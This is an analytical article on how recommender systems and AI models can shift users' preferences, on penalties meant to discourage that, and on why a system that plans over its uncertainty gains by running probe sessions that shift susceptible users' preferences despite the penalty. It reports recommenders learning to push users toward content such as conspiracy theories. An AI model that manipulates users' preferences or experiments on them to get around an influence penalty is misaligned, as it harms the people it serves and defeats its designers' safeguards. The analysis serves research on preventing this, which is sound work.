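# Uncertainty about how people's preferences change, and the incentive it gives AI systems to experiment on users

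## Preference shifts, penalties for causing them, and what the designer does not know

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, posts or products to show a person, usually based on that person's past choices. An AI assistant does much the same when it suggests a recipe or an article. Such systems follow people's tastes, but they can also change them over time. For example, suppose a film service has a subscriber who likes comedies and has no strong feelings about horror. The service has many horror films and puts a few in her list each week, and she watches some because they are there. Two months later, she searches for horror herself and finds most comedies dull. The service's records show that she watches more than she used to.

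*SimUSER* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated film service where language models play the users. When the recommender offered only action and horror, the 50 simulated users came to rate those genres higher, mainly after scrolling through more than 20 pages, and they tended to give lower ratings to genres very different from both. The language models may only have been repeating claims about exposure and liking from their training text, so the result illustrates the worry but does not measure changes in people's preferences.

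The subscriber's preferences are the values she places on the things the service could offer her. Her preference dynamics are the rule by which those values change over time, partly in response to what the service does. Her susceptibility to a suggestion is how far it moves her preferences. She may be glad of her new taste, but a designer who does not trust the service to choose her tastes can add an influence penalty to its objective. This penalty lowers the score when the service moves her preferences away from a stated baseline, which is the course of preferences the designer measures shifts against. The baseline could be her preferences on the day she joined, or the course they would have taken if the service had picked films at random.

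### Preferences as something the system can move

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward that scores each step. The reward function stays fixed throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a parameter θ for the person's preferences (in their broader reading, also her beliefs and emotions), and the transition rule now covers both the world and the person:

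T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

T gives the probability of each possible next state s′ and next preferences θ′, given the present state s, the present preferences θ and the system's action a. The preference dynamics are the part of T that governs θ′.

An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why a system might come to exploit preference shifts. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores his first exposure to them at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will show him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even though its objective contains no instruction to persuade anyone. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that learn to maximise long-run clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, including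 any changes the recommender has already caused.

### A penalty built from records of past choices

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), published two years earlier by a partly different team, turned the idea of a penalty into a working method. The paper represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. The value of the item to her is the product u·x, which is large when the two point the same way. At each step the recommender shows her a slate (a list of items) and she picks one. The records include the slates and her picks but not her preferences.

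The method begins with a neural network that reads a user's past slates and picks and outputs a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step. A formula called the choice model, which the researchers take as known, then converts preferences and a slate into the probability of each pick:

P(x | slate, u) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u·x)

A user picks an item more often if the slate contains a lot of it and if it suits her preferences, and β sets how strictly her picks follow those preferences. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the recorded ones. The training data don't include her true preferences, so the network learns to output preferences that would explain her picks under the formula.

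A designer can then simulate a new recommender before using it on anyone. The recommender proposes a slate, the network and the choice model simulate the user's pick, the simulation adds both to the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how preferences would change if the company deployed the recommender.

The penalty compares that course with two baselines: the user's initial preferences, held fixed, and her preferences under random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues offer as an approximation to having no recommender at all. Since she never lived through the random version, the method has to reconstruct it. One network works backwards from her later choices to her initial preferences, and another runs forward from there under random slates. For each item she picks, the measured shift is

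D = x·u − x·u_base

that is, the item's value under the preferences she has, minus its value under the baseline preferences, summed over the steps and averaged over simulated runs.

A little algebra shows what the penalty asks for. Write r for the value of a pick under her current preferences, r₀ under her initial ones and r_rnd under those she would have had with random recommendations. Subtracting the two shifts with weights ν₁ and ν₂ gives

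r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − r_rnd) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)r + ν₁r₀ + ν₂r_rnd

The penalised recommender scores each pick against three sets of preferences and adds up the scores. In the experiments, the three scores had equal weight.

### What the penalty did in simulation

The researchers tested this on simulated users because they could compare estimated preferences with true ones only in simulation. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users started near 130 degrees. Their preferences changed according to an economic model in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and even more so near 270, which made them more rewarding to serve. The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of length 10, with three quarters used to train the network and the rest to test it.

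The figures below come from what the paper calls oracle training. The recommender learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error over a long horizon) on the actual simulated users, and the researchers computed the penalty from the users' true dynamics. The comparison therefore tests the penalty without error from the fitted network.

| Value of the picks, judged by | No penalty | With penalty |
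|---|---|---|
| the user's preferences at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| her initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| her preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum (from unrounded values) | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender shifted users' preferences away from where they began and into one region of the circle. The items it served there had a value of about zero under users' initial preferences. A recommender that planned only one step ahead shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly, and reached a sum of 9.69. With the penalty, preferences stayed closer to both baselines.

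The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 deserves less weight than its size suggests, since the sum is exactly what the penalised recommender had learned to maximise. Carroll and colleagues describe the result as "slightly lower engagement", but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which is not slight for a company that depends on it. Oddly, the table also shows that the penalised recommender's picks suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so D, measured against the initial preferences, was negative and the penalty became a bonus. A term meant to discourage shifting users' preferences can therefore end up rewarding the recommender for serving preferences they no longer hold.

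The researchers also built the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and they say not every real setting has this property. When they replaced the true dynamics with the fitted network, the scores changed, but the penalised recommender still scored higher.

### What has followed

Later work found problems with the baseline. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including scoring by a person's initial preferences and by the preferences the person would have had if the system did nothing. In one example, Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist. If the system scores by his initial preferences, he stays one, because the system keeps serving his original taste and would pull him back if he drifted away. In another, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Scoring by his initial preferences, or by those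 he would keep if left alone, leads the assistant to push him into poetry, which changes his preferences for the worse. Each of the eight objectives either permitted influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable course.

A field experiment has since tested something close to the random baseline on real people. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalised feed of 2 million users of an Indian video platform with randomly chosen posts and compared them with 6 million others. Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35%. The users saw 27% fewer posts that the study classed as toxic, but they became 18% more likely to share such a post once they saw it. A survey found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a shift of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that fixed tastes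 drive most of this behaviour. This should lower confidence that feeds reshape people quickly, but it does not show that they never do, because a month is short and earlier personalisation may already have shaped these users' tastes. The drop in use also complicates the baseline, since people on random recommendations see less content as well as different content.

A penalty also needs some model of the dynamics to have any effect, as Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove for one class of recommenders. In their model the service never recommends harmful items, but users who ignore its suggestions may find some elsewhere. The chance of harm is then

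P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × (harmful items' share of the user's total preference)

If preferences never change, that share is constant, and the only way to reduce harm is to get more clicks. So the recommender that maximises clicks is optimal no matter how heavily the designer weights the harm penalty. If each pick pulls the user's tastes towards the item picked, the share changes and the best policy is different.

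Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the penalty with a limit. They cap the distance between a user's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, both in total and at any one step. Because they compare averages, opposite shifts can cancel, so an action equally likely to move someone sharply in either direction could count as no influence. They offer no fitted model of how people change, and they write that preference evolution "must be learned rather than assumed".

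### Three unknowns

According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), designers have so far either used ready-made models of how preferences change, such as those from research on how opinions spread, or learned models from data. Chee and colleagues' attraction rule is ready-made, while the 2022 network learns from data. Learning from data is hard because the same record of choices can have several explanations.

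Suppose the subscriber's records show her watching more and more horror. She may have liked horror all along and had little chance to show it, in which case the designer was wrong about her present preferences and nothing has shifted. The suggestions may have changed her taste, which is a fact about her preference dynamics. Or she may simply click whatever is at the top of the list, in which case the designer was wrong about how her choices relate to her preferences. An influence penalty should apply only if her taste really changed.

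Changes in users' preferences are harder to identify on real platforms because the recommender is learning too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign left users more engaged after it ended. The researchers attribute much of the effect to the recommender, which had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed their feeds. Someone reading only the activity logs could easily have mistaken this for a lasting change of taste.

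The 2022 method treats the three unknowns differently. It fixes the link between choices and preferences in advance, because Carroll and colleagues judged it too difficult to learn this link together with hidden preferences and their dynamics without some such assumption. It keeps a full probability distribution over present preferences and revises it as new choices come in, but it has only one trained network for the dynamics.

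Probability theory has standard terms for what is missing. Imagine that the service considers two models of the subscriber, one in which she is steady and one in which suggestions move her easily, and gives each a probability of one half. Those starting probabilities are the prior. After a week of horror suggestions the service shows her a mixed list. The steady model gives her a 20% chance of picking the horror film and the easily-moved model gives 60%. These figures, the probability of what happened under each model, are the likelihoods. She picks the horror film. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1 for the steady model and 0.3 for the other, and rescaling so that they add up to one gives 25% and 75%. The result is the posterior: the probabilities the system assigns to rival models of her preference dynamics after seeing the data. (The numbers are invented.)

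The network's distribution over preferences resembles a posterior over what the user likes now, given that the network's learned rule of preference change is correct. A network that processes whole histories can detect some differences in how readily people's preferences change, since some users' choices swing after every slate while others' hold steady. The 2022 simulation contained few such differences, because every simulated user had the same setting for how readily preferences change. The network also assigns no probability to its rule being wrong. For a new subscriber with no history, it produces one estimated penalty for a month of horror films, and the designer cannot tell from that figure how different the penalty would be under another rule that fits the records equally well.

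## Computing the penalty over a range of possible models

A single fitted model can be badly wrong about the recommender that the penalty is meant to restrain. In the 2022 experiments, Carroll and colleagues scored their unpenalised recommender twice, once with the simulated users' true dynamics and once with the fitted network. Their tables imply that the shift D from users' initial preferences was 7.57 under the true dynamics but 4.30 under the network. The shift from random recommendations was 8.58 under the true dynamics and 3.53 under the network. A penalty computed from the network would have been about half the right size.

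A designer can instead compute the penalty under many models that fit the records and average the results, giving more weight to the more probable models. Carroll and colleagues already average over simulated users and their choices, but always under one network. Averaging over models as well would extend their method, and they did not test it. The extension borrows from Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which a system starts with probabilities over the ways its environment might work and revises them as it acts. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) survey the field in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*.

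### From a family of models to one number

The designer begins by choosing a family of models, which is a set of rules for preference change with some numbers left open. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three effects from psychology into such rules. The simplest is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. If u is the user's preferences and x the item she sees, then

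u_next = u + γ(x − u)

Each time the service shows the item, her preferences move a fraction γ of the way towards it, so γ represents her susceptibility. A second rule, for hedonic adaptation (the tendency of feelings to return to a usual level), replaces x with a fixed resting point, and her preferences drift back there whatever the service shows. Under the third rule, operant conditioning, her preferences move towards items that turn out better than she expected and away from those that turn out worse.

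The penalty depends heavily on the choice of rule. A month of horror films produces a large shift under mere exposure and none under adaptation alone. Under the third rule, the direction of the shift depends on whether the films were better than she expected. A designer who is unsure which rule is right can include all three, or mixtures of them.

Next comes the prior over the rules and the values of γ. Experiments offer some guidance. In one that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw repeated pictures of invented products, and each extra showing raised their ratings of the products' proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. It is a long way from there to someone's taste in films, and Curmei and colleagues say their formulas need testing on real data before anyone uses them in a real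 system. They also criticise the 2022 simulation for adopting an economic model of preference change without discussing whether that effect occurs among users of recommenders. (If every model in the family is wrong, averaging over them does not help.)

The system then uses its records to update the prior. The arithmetic is the same as for the steady and easily-moved models of the subscriber, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) applies it to a whole history of actions and their results. The records don't include her preferences, so to find the probability of her picks under a model, the system has to consider every course her preferences could have taken. It uses the choice model to calculate the probability of her picks given each course, then averages these probabilities, weighting each course by how probable it is under the model.

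To evaluate a policy (a rule for choosing slates), the system draws a model from the posterior and runs the policy on a simulated user who follows that model. It measures her shift from the baseline. If the baseline is her course under random recommendations, the system simulates that under the same model too. It repeats this with fresh draws and averages. The objective is

J(π) = E[B(π, m)] − λ E[S(π, m)]

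where π is the policy, m the model, B the benefit to the user or the company, S the shift, and λ the weight the designer gives to influence. E is the average over models, weighted by the posterior, and over chance events in each simulation.

A designer may not know how susceptible a person is, but that susceptibility stays the same from day to day, so each simulation run should keep the model it drew at the start. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), simulations with several learned models typically draw a new one at every step. Redrawing can change the answer considerably. Suppose γ is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability, and the subscriber sees ten similar horror films under the mere-exposure rule. If each run keeps its γ, she stays where she was in half the runs and moves 89% of the way to the films in the other half, for an average of 45%. If each run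 redraws γ at every step, it simulates someone whose susceptibility changes from one evening to the next. The average is then 65%, and she stays where she was in fewer than one run in a thousand.

Using a standard formula can introduce the same mistake. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual one-step prediction, which averages the models' predictions, weighted by the system's current beliefs. This is correct for a single step, but chaining such predictions over many steps without updating the beliefs amounts to drawing the model again from the same beliefs at every step.

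### Expected shift and expected size of shift

Suppose the service is considering a series of political documentaries. Under one model, the series moves the subscriber two points towards a party. Under another, equally probable model, it irritates her and moves her two points away. The expected shift is zero, so a penalty on the expected shift is also zero, even though both models predict that the series will change her views. Kanwal and Tran's limit on average preferences has this weakness, and so does the signed measure D. The expected size of the shift, in either direction, is two points, so a penalty on the size would count the change.

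Penalising the expected size would penalise even a recommender identical to the baseline. People's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, so if the system simulates a user twice under random recommendations, the user's preferences will follow two somewhat different courses, and the distance between them will be positive.

Within each model, the designer could average the shift for each user, take the size of that average, and then average the sizes over models. Random drift then mostly cancels, while opposite predictions from different models do not. But a push that could move a user's preferences sharply in either direction under a single model would still cancel. Using the same random numbers in both simulations seems better. Two identical recommenders then produce identical preference changes, and the sharp push still counts because it occurs in only one of the two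 runs.

### Why a squared penalty makes the system cautious

Squaring the shift also prevents opposite shifts from cancelling, and it makes the system respond to its own uncertainty. For any uncertain quantity S,

E[S²] = (E[S])² + Var(S)

The variance, Var(S), measures how widely the possible shifts spread around their mean. An action with an uncertain effect therefore receives a larger penalty than an action with the same expected effect and no uncertainty.

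Let a be the number of tailored sessions the service gives the subscriber each week, meaning sessions built around the items she is most likely to watch. Each brings a benefit b and shifts her preferences by her susceptibility θ, which has mean μ and variance σ² under the posterior. The objective with a squared penalty, and the best choice of a, are

J = ba − λa²(μ² + σ²)

a* = b / (2λ(μ² + σ²))

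If b and λ are both 1 and the system assigns probability 1 to her susceptibility being 0.5, the best number is two sessions a week. If it instead assigns equal probability to 0 and 1, the mean is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.25 and the best number falls to one. With a plain linear penalty, the objective would be a(b − λμ), which doesn't depend on the variance, so the system would treat the two cases alike.

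Control theorists found the same effect decades ago. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) derives it for a controller that pushes a system back towards a target without knowing exactly how strongly the system responds. A controller that treats its best estimate of the response, μ, as certain divides its push by U + μ², where U is the cost of pushing. One that minimises the expected squared error divides by U + μ² + σ², so its push shrinks as its uncertainty σ grows. Klenske and Hennig also describe a drawback called the turn-off phenomenon. A very uncertain controller hardly acts, and its small actions reveal little, so it stays uncertain and inactive. In a recommender, this could protect a user whose preferences change easily, but it would also deny harmless sessions to a user whose preferences are stable.

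The caution comes from the shape of the penalty. A convex penalty, such as the square of the shift, rises faster and faster as the shift grows, so larger shifts than expected raise the average penalty more than smaller ones lower it. Capping the penalty can have the opposite effect. If the penalty equals the shift but never exceeds 1, a certain shift of 1 has a penalty of 1, while an even chance of 0 or 2 has an average penalty of only 0.5, so the system would prefer the action whose effect it understands less.

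### One susceptibility for everyone, or one each

The designer also has to decide whether the model should use one susceptibility value for all users or a separate value for each. A single value is quick to learn but ignores differences between users. Separate values account for those differences, even though the system has very little data on any one person.

Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, faced this choice with a health app that sends suggestions to be active. They use partial pooling, which splits each person's response in two:

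response of user i = population average + personal deviation of user i

The method estimates from the data how much people tend to differ from the average. The more they differ, the more it relies on the user's own data rather than everyone's. For a new user, it adds the uncertainty about the average to the variation between people.

Tomkins and colleagues tested this in a simulation built from a six-week trial with 41 adults. In one version, an activity suggestion was the better message in 75% of situations for half the simulated users and in 25% for the rest. A fully pooled algorithm barely learned to tell the groups apart, sending the suggestion 49% of the time to the first and 46% to the second. A partially pooled algorithm sent it 59% and 36% of the time. Estimating each user's responses separately also distinguished the groups but took longer, and full pooling did best when all users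 were alike. The outcome was step count, so the result concerns differences in how people respond to messages and does not measure lasting changes in what they want.

Pooling can also make a squared penalty too small. Suppose half of the service's subscribers have a susceptibility of 0 and half have 1. If a model with one value for everyone is trained on a million of them, its estimate will settle near 0.5, with a variance close to zero. By the formula above, the service will then give every new subscriber two tailored sessions a week. It should give each of them one, because a new subscriber's susceptibility could still be either 0 or 1, and more data about other people won't show which.

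### Exact posteriors, ensembles and whether to believe them

Computing the posterior over two possible susceptibilities takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a neural network with many parameters, computing the exact posterior is infeasible, so designers usually use an ensemble instead. The designer trains several networks on the same records from different random starting points, treats them as samples from the posterior, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

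*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes ensembles as the best-performing method in practice for large models, but not one guaranteed to cover the posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that they can be understood as a particular form of Bayesian inference. This supports using ensembles in principle, but it does not establish whether the disagreement among five networks matches their actual error.

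*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results. On data like the training data, large ensembles of ordinary networks beat ensembles of Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their parameters. But the Bayesian ensembles did better on measures of how well a method handles unfamiliar data. An influence penalty depends heavily on unfamiliar data, because a new recommender will show people slates that were rare in the old records.

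A designer can check part of this. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test for methods that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Across all cases in which a method reports the same distribution of predictions, the average squared gap between those predictions and the true frequency should equal the variance the method reports. Hoarau found that methods whose predictions were about equally good differed substantially on this test, so a film service should not choose an ensemble on accuracy alone. The service could run the test on whether subscribers pick a horror film, but not directly on their preferences, which nobody observes.

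Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, provides the most detailed recent check of an ensemble penalty, using a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. Five predictors each forecast the robot's movements, and their disagreement reduces the reward. At 100 steps, forecasts tended to be worse where the predictors disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and true error, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But the disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of them fell within one standard deviation of the forecast, when about 68% should have.

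One cause resembles the redrawing mistake. After each step, the released code averaged the five predictors' forecasts and used that average as the next starting point for all five, which erased the differences that would otherwise have built up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecasts, coverage rose to 33%, still less than half of what it should be. The predictors also share most of their network, which limits how much their forecasts can differ.

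Singh studied one robot, one gait and one dataset and trained no policy, so the practical effect of the error is unknown. The distinction between ranking and scale still applies to the influence penalty. A correct ranking may be enough to decide which of two recommenders needs closer inspection, but a squared penalty also requires the right scale. If the reported standard deviation is a third of the true one, the reported variance is a ninth of the true variance, and the service in the example above would give 1.8 tailored sessions a week instead of one. A larger λ could correct for an error of constant size, but in Singh's tests the error grew with the length of the forecast.

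### What averaging hides

Suppose one recommender shifts each of 1,000 subscribers by 0.2, and another shifts 990 of them by 0.1 and the other ten by 10. The average shift is 0.2 for the first and 0.199 for the second, so a linear penalty is slightly lower for the second, even though it drastically changes ten people's tastes. Squaring each person's shift before averaging gives penalties of 0.04 and 1.01, so the second recommender's penalty is about 25 times as large. Squaring after averaging would still give the second recommender a slightly lower penalty.

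Even the squared penalty relies on the model being right about those ten people. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a model's uncertainty estimates may be accurate overall but inaccurate for rare groups where safety matters most. Ten unusually susceptible people among a thousand are such a group, and errors about them would have little effect on any overall test of the model.

Very different situations can also produce the same average over people and models. A recommender that is certain to shift one user in a hundred by 10 has an average shift of 0.1 and an average squared shift of 1. So does a recommender that has a 1% chance of shifting every user by 10. A company might reasonably treat a certain harm to a few people differently from a small risk to everyone, but to do this it must keep the results for each user under each model before averaging. Some designers may prefer to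 penalise the worst shift under any model that remains plausible, and accept a more restrictive system.

### A running example

A small example shows how the averaged penalty affects a system's choices. The subscriber's susceptibility θ is either 0 or 1, and the system gives each a probability of one half. At every visit, the system chooses between a tailored session and a plain one that is the same for everybody. The tailored session has a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 4θ. The plain session has neither.

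| | If she is steady (θ = 0) | If she is easily moved (θ = 1) | Average under present beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored session | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Plain session | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average for tailoring is 1 − 4 × ½ = −1, so the plain session is better. The choice is the same whether the penalty uses the expected shift, its expected size or its expected square, because θ is either 0 or 1 and all three equal one half. Tailoring would be better only if the probability that she is easily moved were below one quarter.

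Now suppose the system plans as if its current beliefs will never change, which may be called frozen-posterior planning. It compares −1 with 0 at every visit and always chooses the plain session. If plain sessions reveal nothing about her susceptibility, the probability stays at one half and she never gets a tailored session, even if she is steady and each one would bring a net benefit of 1. The calculation leaves out what the system might learn from her reaction to a single tailored session.

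## Why a system that plans ahead gains by testing its users

Suppose one tailored session is enough to show whether the subscriber is easily moved or steady, because her choices will change over the next few days only if she is easily moved. A session is a probe if the system gives it to her at least partly to learn from her reaction.

Under the system's present beliefs, this probe has an expected value of −1. But if she comes back for ten more sessions, the system can use what it learned. It tailors all ten if she proved steady, for a gain of 10, and returns to plain sessions if she proved easily moved, for a gain of 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the knowledge is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the probe's expected net gain is 4. Plain sessions throughout are worth 0, so the system probes, and it does the same with every new subscriber. Half of them are easily moved, and the probe shifts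 their preferences even though the objective penalizes doing so.

The penalty also makes the test worth running. The value of a tailored session is 1 − λθ, with λ = 4 in the example. If λ is below 1, tailoring is best for everyone, so knowing her susceptibility would change nothing. If λ is between 1 and 2, tailoring is still better on average, so the system starts with it and learns her susceptibility along the way. Above 2, plain sessions are better on average, but a test is still worthwhile as long as 1 − λ/2 + 5 is positive, which means λ must be below 12. So when λ is between 2 and 12, the penalty deters a system that ignores future learning, but a system that plans for it will still run the test.

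### Planning over beliefs

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the state describes the world. A system that plans over its beliefs adds its own posterior to the state. Its plan then accounts for how a session can change both what the user likes and what the system believes about the user.

In the example, the posterior is a single number p, the probability that she is easily moved. If n visits remain, the best achievable value is

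V_n(p) = max{ V_{n−1}(p), 1 − 4p + (1 − p)(n − 1) }

The system can give her a plain session, which leaves its belief unchanged and uses up one visit. Or it can give her a tailored session, which is worth 1 − 4p immediately. With probability 1 − p, the system learns from the tailored session that she is steady, and each of the remaining n − 1 visits is then worth 1. With eleven visits and p = ½, testing her now is worth 4 and waiting one visit is worth 3.5, so the system tests new subscribers on their first visit.

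The formula also shows how much more willing the system is to tailor a session when it plans ahead. If its beliefs are fixed, it tailors only if p is below one quarter. If it can learn and has eleven visits left, it tailors whenever p is below 11/14, or about 79%. Even if it were 75% confident that each subscriber in a group was easily moved, it would test all of them and shift the preferences of three quarters.

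A system may arrive at the same behaviour without computing a posterior. The averaged objective J(π) scores a policy by simulating users, each of whom has a fixed susceptibility throughout the run. If the policy can respond to a user's history, the rule "tailor once, and continue only if her choices hold steady" scores 4. A training method that searches for high-scoring policies therefore tends to favour that rule.

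### Certain, cautious and dual controllers

Control engineers have studied this problem since Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). A controller that doesn't fully understand a process has to steer it towards a target, but can also disturb it to find out how it responds. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, say that a control has a dual effect if it influences the controller's estimates as well as the process's state. They distinguish controllers that use only past measurements from those that also anticipate future ones. A controller can anticipate a measurement by working out how probable each result is and what it would do in response.

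A certainty-equivalent controller treats its best estimate as the truth. A cautious controller averages over its uncertainty but ignores how its actions affect later uncertainty. A dual controller also accounts for that effect. In the running example, the penalty is proportional to θ, so only the mean of θ matters and the first two controllers choose the plain session. Under the squared penalty, the cautious controller would tailor less than the certainty-equivalent one. Only the dual controller gives the subscriber a tailored session to learn about θ.

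Bar-Shalom and Tse compared such controllers on a small two-step problem. The controller's task is to keep a number near zero while a known force pushes it upwards. The controller can push back, but the strength and even the direction of its push's effect are uncertain. The table gives two of their seven cases, which differ only in the controller's initial estimate of that strength. The costs are averages over 10,000 simulated runs.

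| Controller | First push, estimate −0.5 | Cost | First push, estimate 0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Cautious | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Dual (approximate) | 2.00 | 12.65 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best found by search | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

If the estimate is zero, a push has no expected effect, so the first two controllers don't push, learn nothing and end up with a cost of 24.10. Two other algorithms, both designed to learn, also stay at zero. The dual controller pushes to learn the effect, and its cost is 22% lower.

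When the estimate is not zero, the controller pushes anyway, and it learns from the results without extra experiments. Caution then matters much more than probing. In all six such cases, the cautious controller did better than the approximate dual one, by 0.6% to 8%.

The running example resembles the case with an estimate of zero, because its plain sessions reveal nothing. The system has a reason to probe only because of this assumption. If a plain session also revealed the subscriber's susceptibility, starting with one would be worth 5 and starting with the tailored probe only 4. A service whose ordinary recommendations already show how people respond has less to gain from extra tests.

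Klenske and Hennig note that a controller needs at least two steps remaining for probing to appear, since on its last step it has no later decision to improve. They also note that exact dual control is practically unsolvable for most systems. Even their simplest example has no closed formula, so they estimate the answer by sampling. Any real system would therefore use an approximation, which would affect how much it probes.

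### Why informative actions tend to be influential ones

Some actions teach the system nothing extra. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, reviews the classical condition for this. In a linear system with known responses and constant measurement noise, a control moves the state but cannot change how accurately the controller knows it. Every action is then equally informative, and a controller loses nothing by acting on its best estimate. (Later work by other researchers found a flaw in the proof that such a controller is optimal only under this condition, but the condition is still sufficient.)

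Corva gives an example of how easily this fails to hold. A controller either stays where it is or moves two units away, to a place where its sensor is noisier. The two actions would be equally informative if the noise were constant, but because the noise grows with distance, staying yields about three times as much information as moving.

Uncertainty about susceptibility breaks the condition in a different way, because susceptibility multiplies the effect of whatever the system does. Under the mere-exposure rule, a subscriber's preferences move by γ(x − u), where γ is her susceptibility, x is the film and u is her present taste. If the film is close to her taste, her preferences hardly change, whatever γ is. A film far from her taste changes them a lot if γ is high and not at all if γ is zero, so it reveals much more about γ, but it also shifts her preferences the most. A designer therefore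 can't assume that the system can learn about susceptibility without changing people's preferences.

### The part of future cost that rewards learning

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, isolate the incentive in about the simplest model that has one. The system chooses an input u and observes

y = θu + e

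where θ is unknown and e is random noise with variance 1. The system's belief about θ is a bell curve with mean m and variance P. After the observation, the new variance is P/(1 + Pu²). If P starts at 1, an input of 1 halves it and an input of 2 cuts it to 0.2. The new mean is

m_next = m + √η × w

where η is the fall in variance and w is a random number that averages zero. A larger input makes the estimate move more, but the system can't predict which way, so on average the mean stays at m.

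Wang and colleagues then split the expected future cost into two parts. The first is the future cost if the system were told θ before continuing, averaged over its present beliefs about θ. No input can change this part in expectation, because the system expects its beliefs after learning to match its present ones on average. The second is the extra cost of not knowing θ, and the whole incentive to explore comes from this part.

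Their theorem applies to one unknown number with bell-curve beliefs and a single planning step. The same subtraction works for the subscriber, with values in place of costs. If the system knew her susceptibility, her ten later sessions would be worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, or 5 on average. Under its present beliefs, and with no later chance to test her, they are worth 0, so the system loses 5 by not knowing. A perfect probe would remove that loss, and the system weighs this gain against the 1 it gives up by probing.

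In their model, learning does not always help the system. When the best immediate input is m and the future cost is m² + P, an observation lowers the variance P but also spreads out the possible values of m, which raises the average of m² by exactly the same amount. The expected future cost stays the same, so the system has no reason to explore. If the future cost is m² + 2P, the observation lowers 2P by more than it raises the average of m², so exploring helps. With m and P both equal to 1, the best input then rises from 1 to about 1.2, and the system adds the extra 0.2 only to learn more.

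### The gain comes from choosing afterwards

A test that correctly shows whether the subscriber is easily moved also leaves the system's expected belief unchanged. Before the test, the probability that she is easily moved is one half. Afterwards it is 1 or 0, with equal chances, which averages one half. The system therefore can't run the test to raise the probability it assigns to her being steady, because on average that probability stays the same.

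The gain comes entirely from being able to choose the later sessions after seeing the result. If the system had to fix all ten in advance, ten tailored sessions would be worth −10 in expectation and ten plain ones 0, with or without the test. The value of information is the difference that the freedom to respond makes:

value of information = E[value of the best choice after the result] − value of the best choice now

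For the subscriber, this is 5 − 0. The first term can't be smaller than the second, since a system can always ignore a result and do what it would have done anyway. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, conclude that receiving and using perfect information never lowers expected utility. So for a system that plans correctly, the only thing that counts against a probe is any utility lost in getting the information.

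### Noisy reactions

People rarely react so clearly. The subscriber might watch more horror because a friend was visiting, or her taste might change without showing in her choices for weeks. Suppose the system reads her reaction correctly with probability q and gets only one reading. It tailors the later sessions only after a reading of "steady", which happens half the time. She is then easily moved with probability 1 − q, so each tailored session is worth 1 − 4(1 − q), and the reading is worth

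10 × ½ × (4q − 3) = 20q − 15

| Reading is right | Value of the reading | Net of the probe's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 3 | 2 |
| 75% or less | 0 | −1 |

At 75%, a "steady" result still leaves a one-in-four chance that she is easily moved, which is just enough to make tailoring worthless. The system would act the same way whatever the result, so the result has no value.

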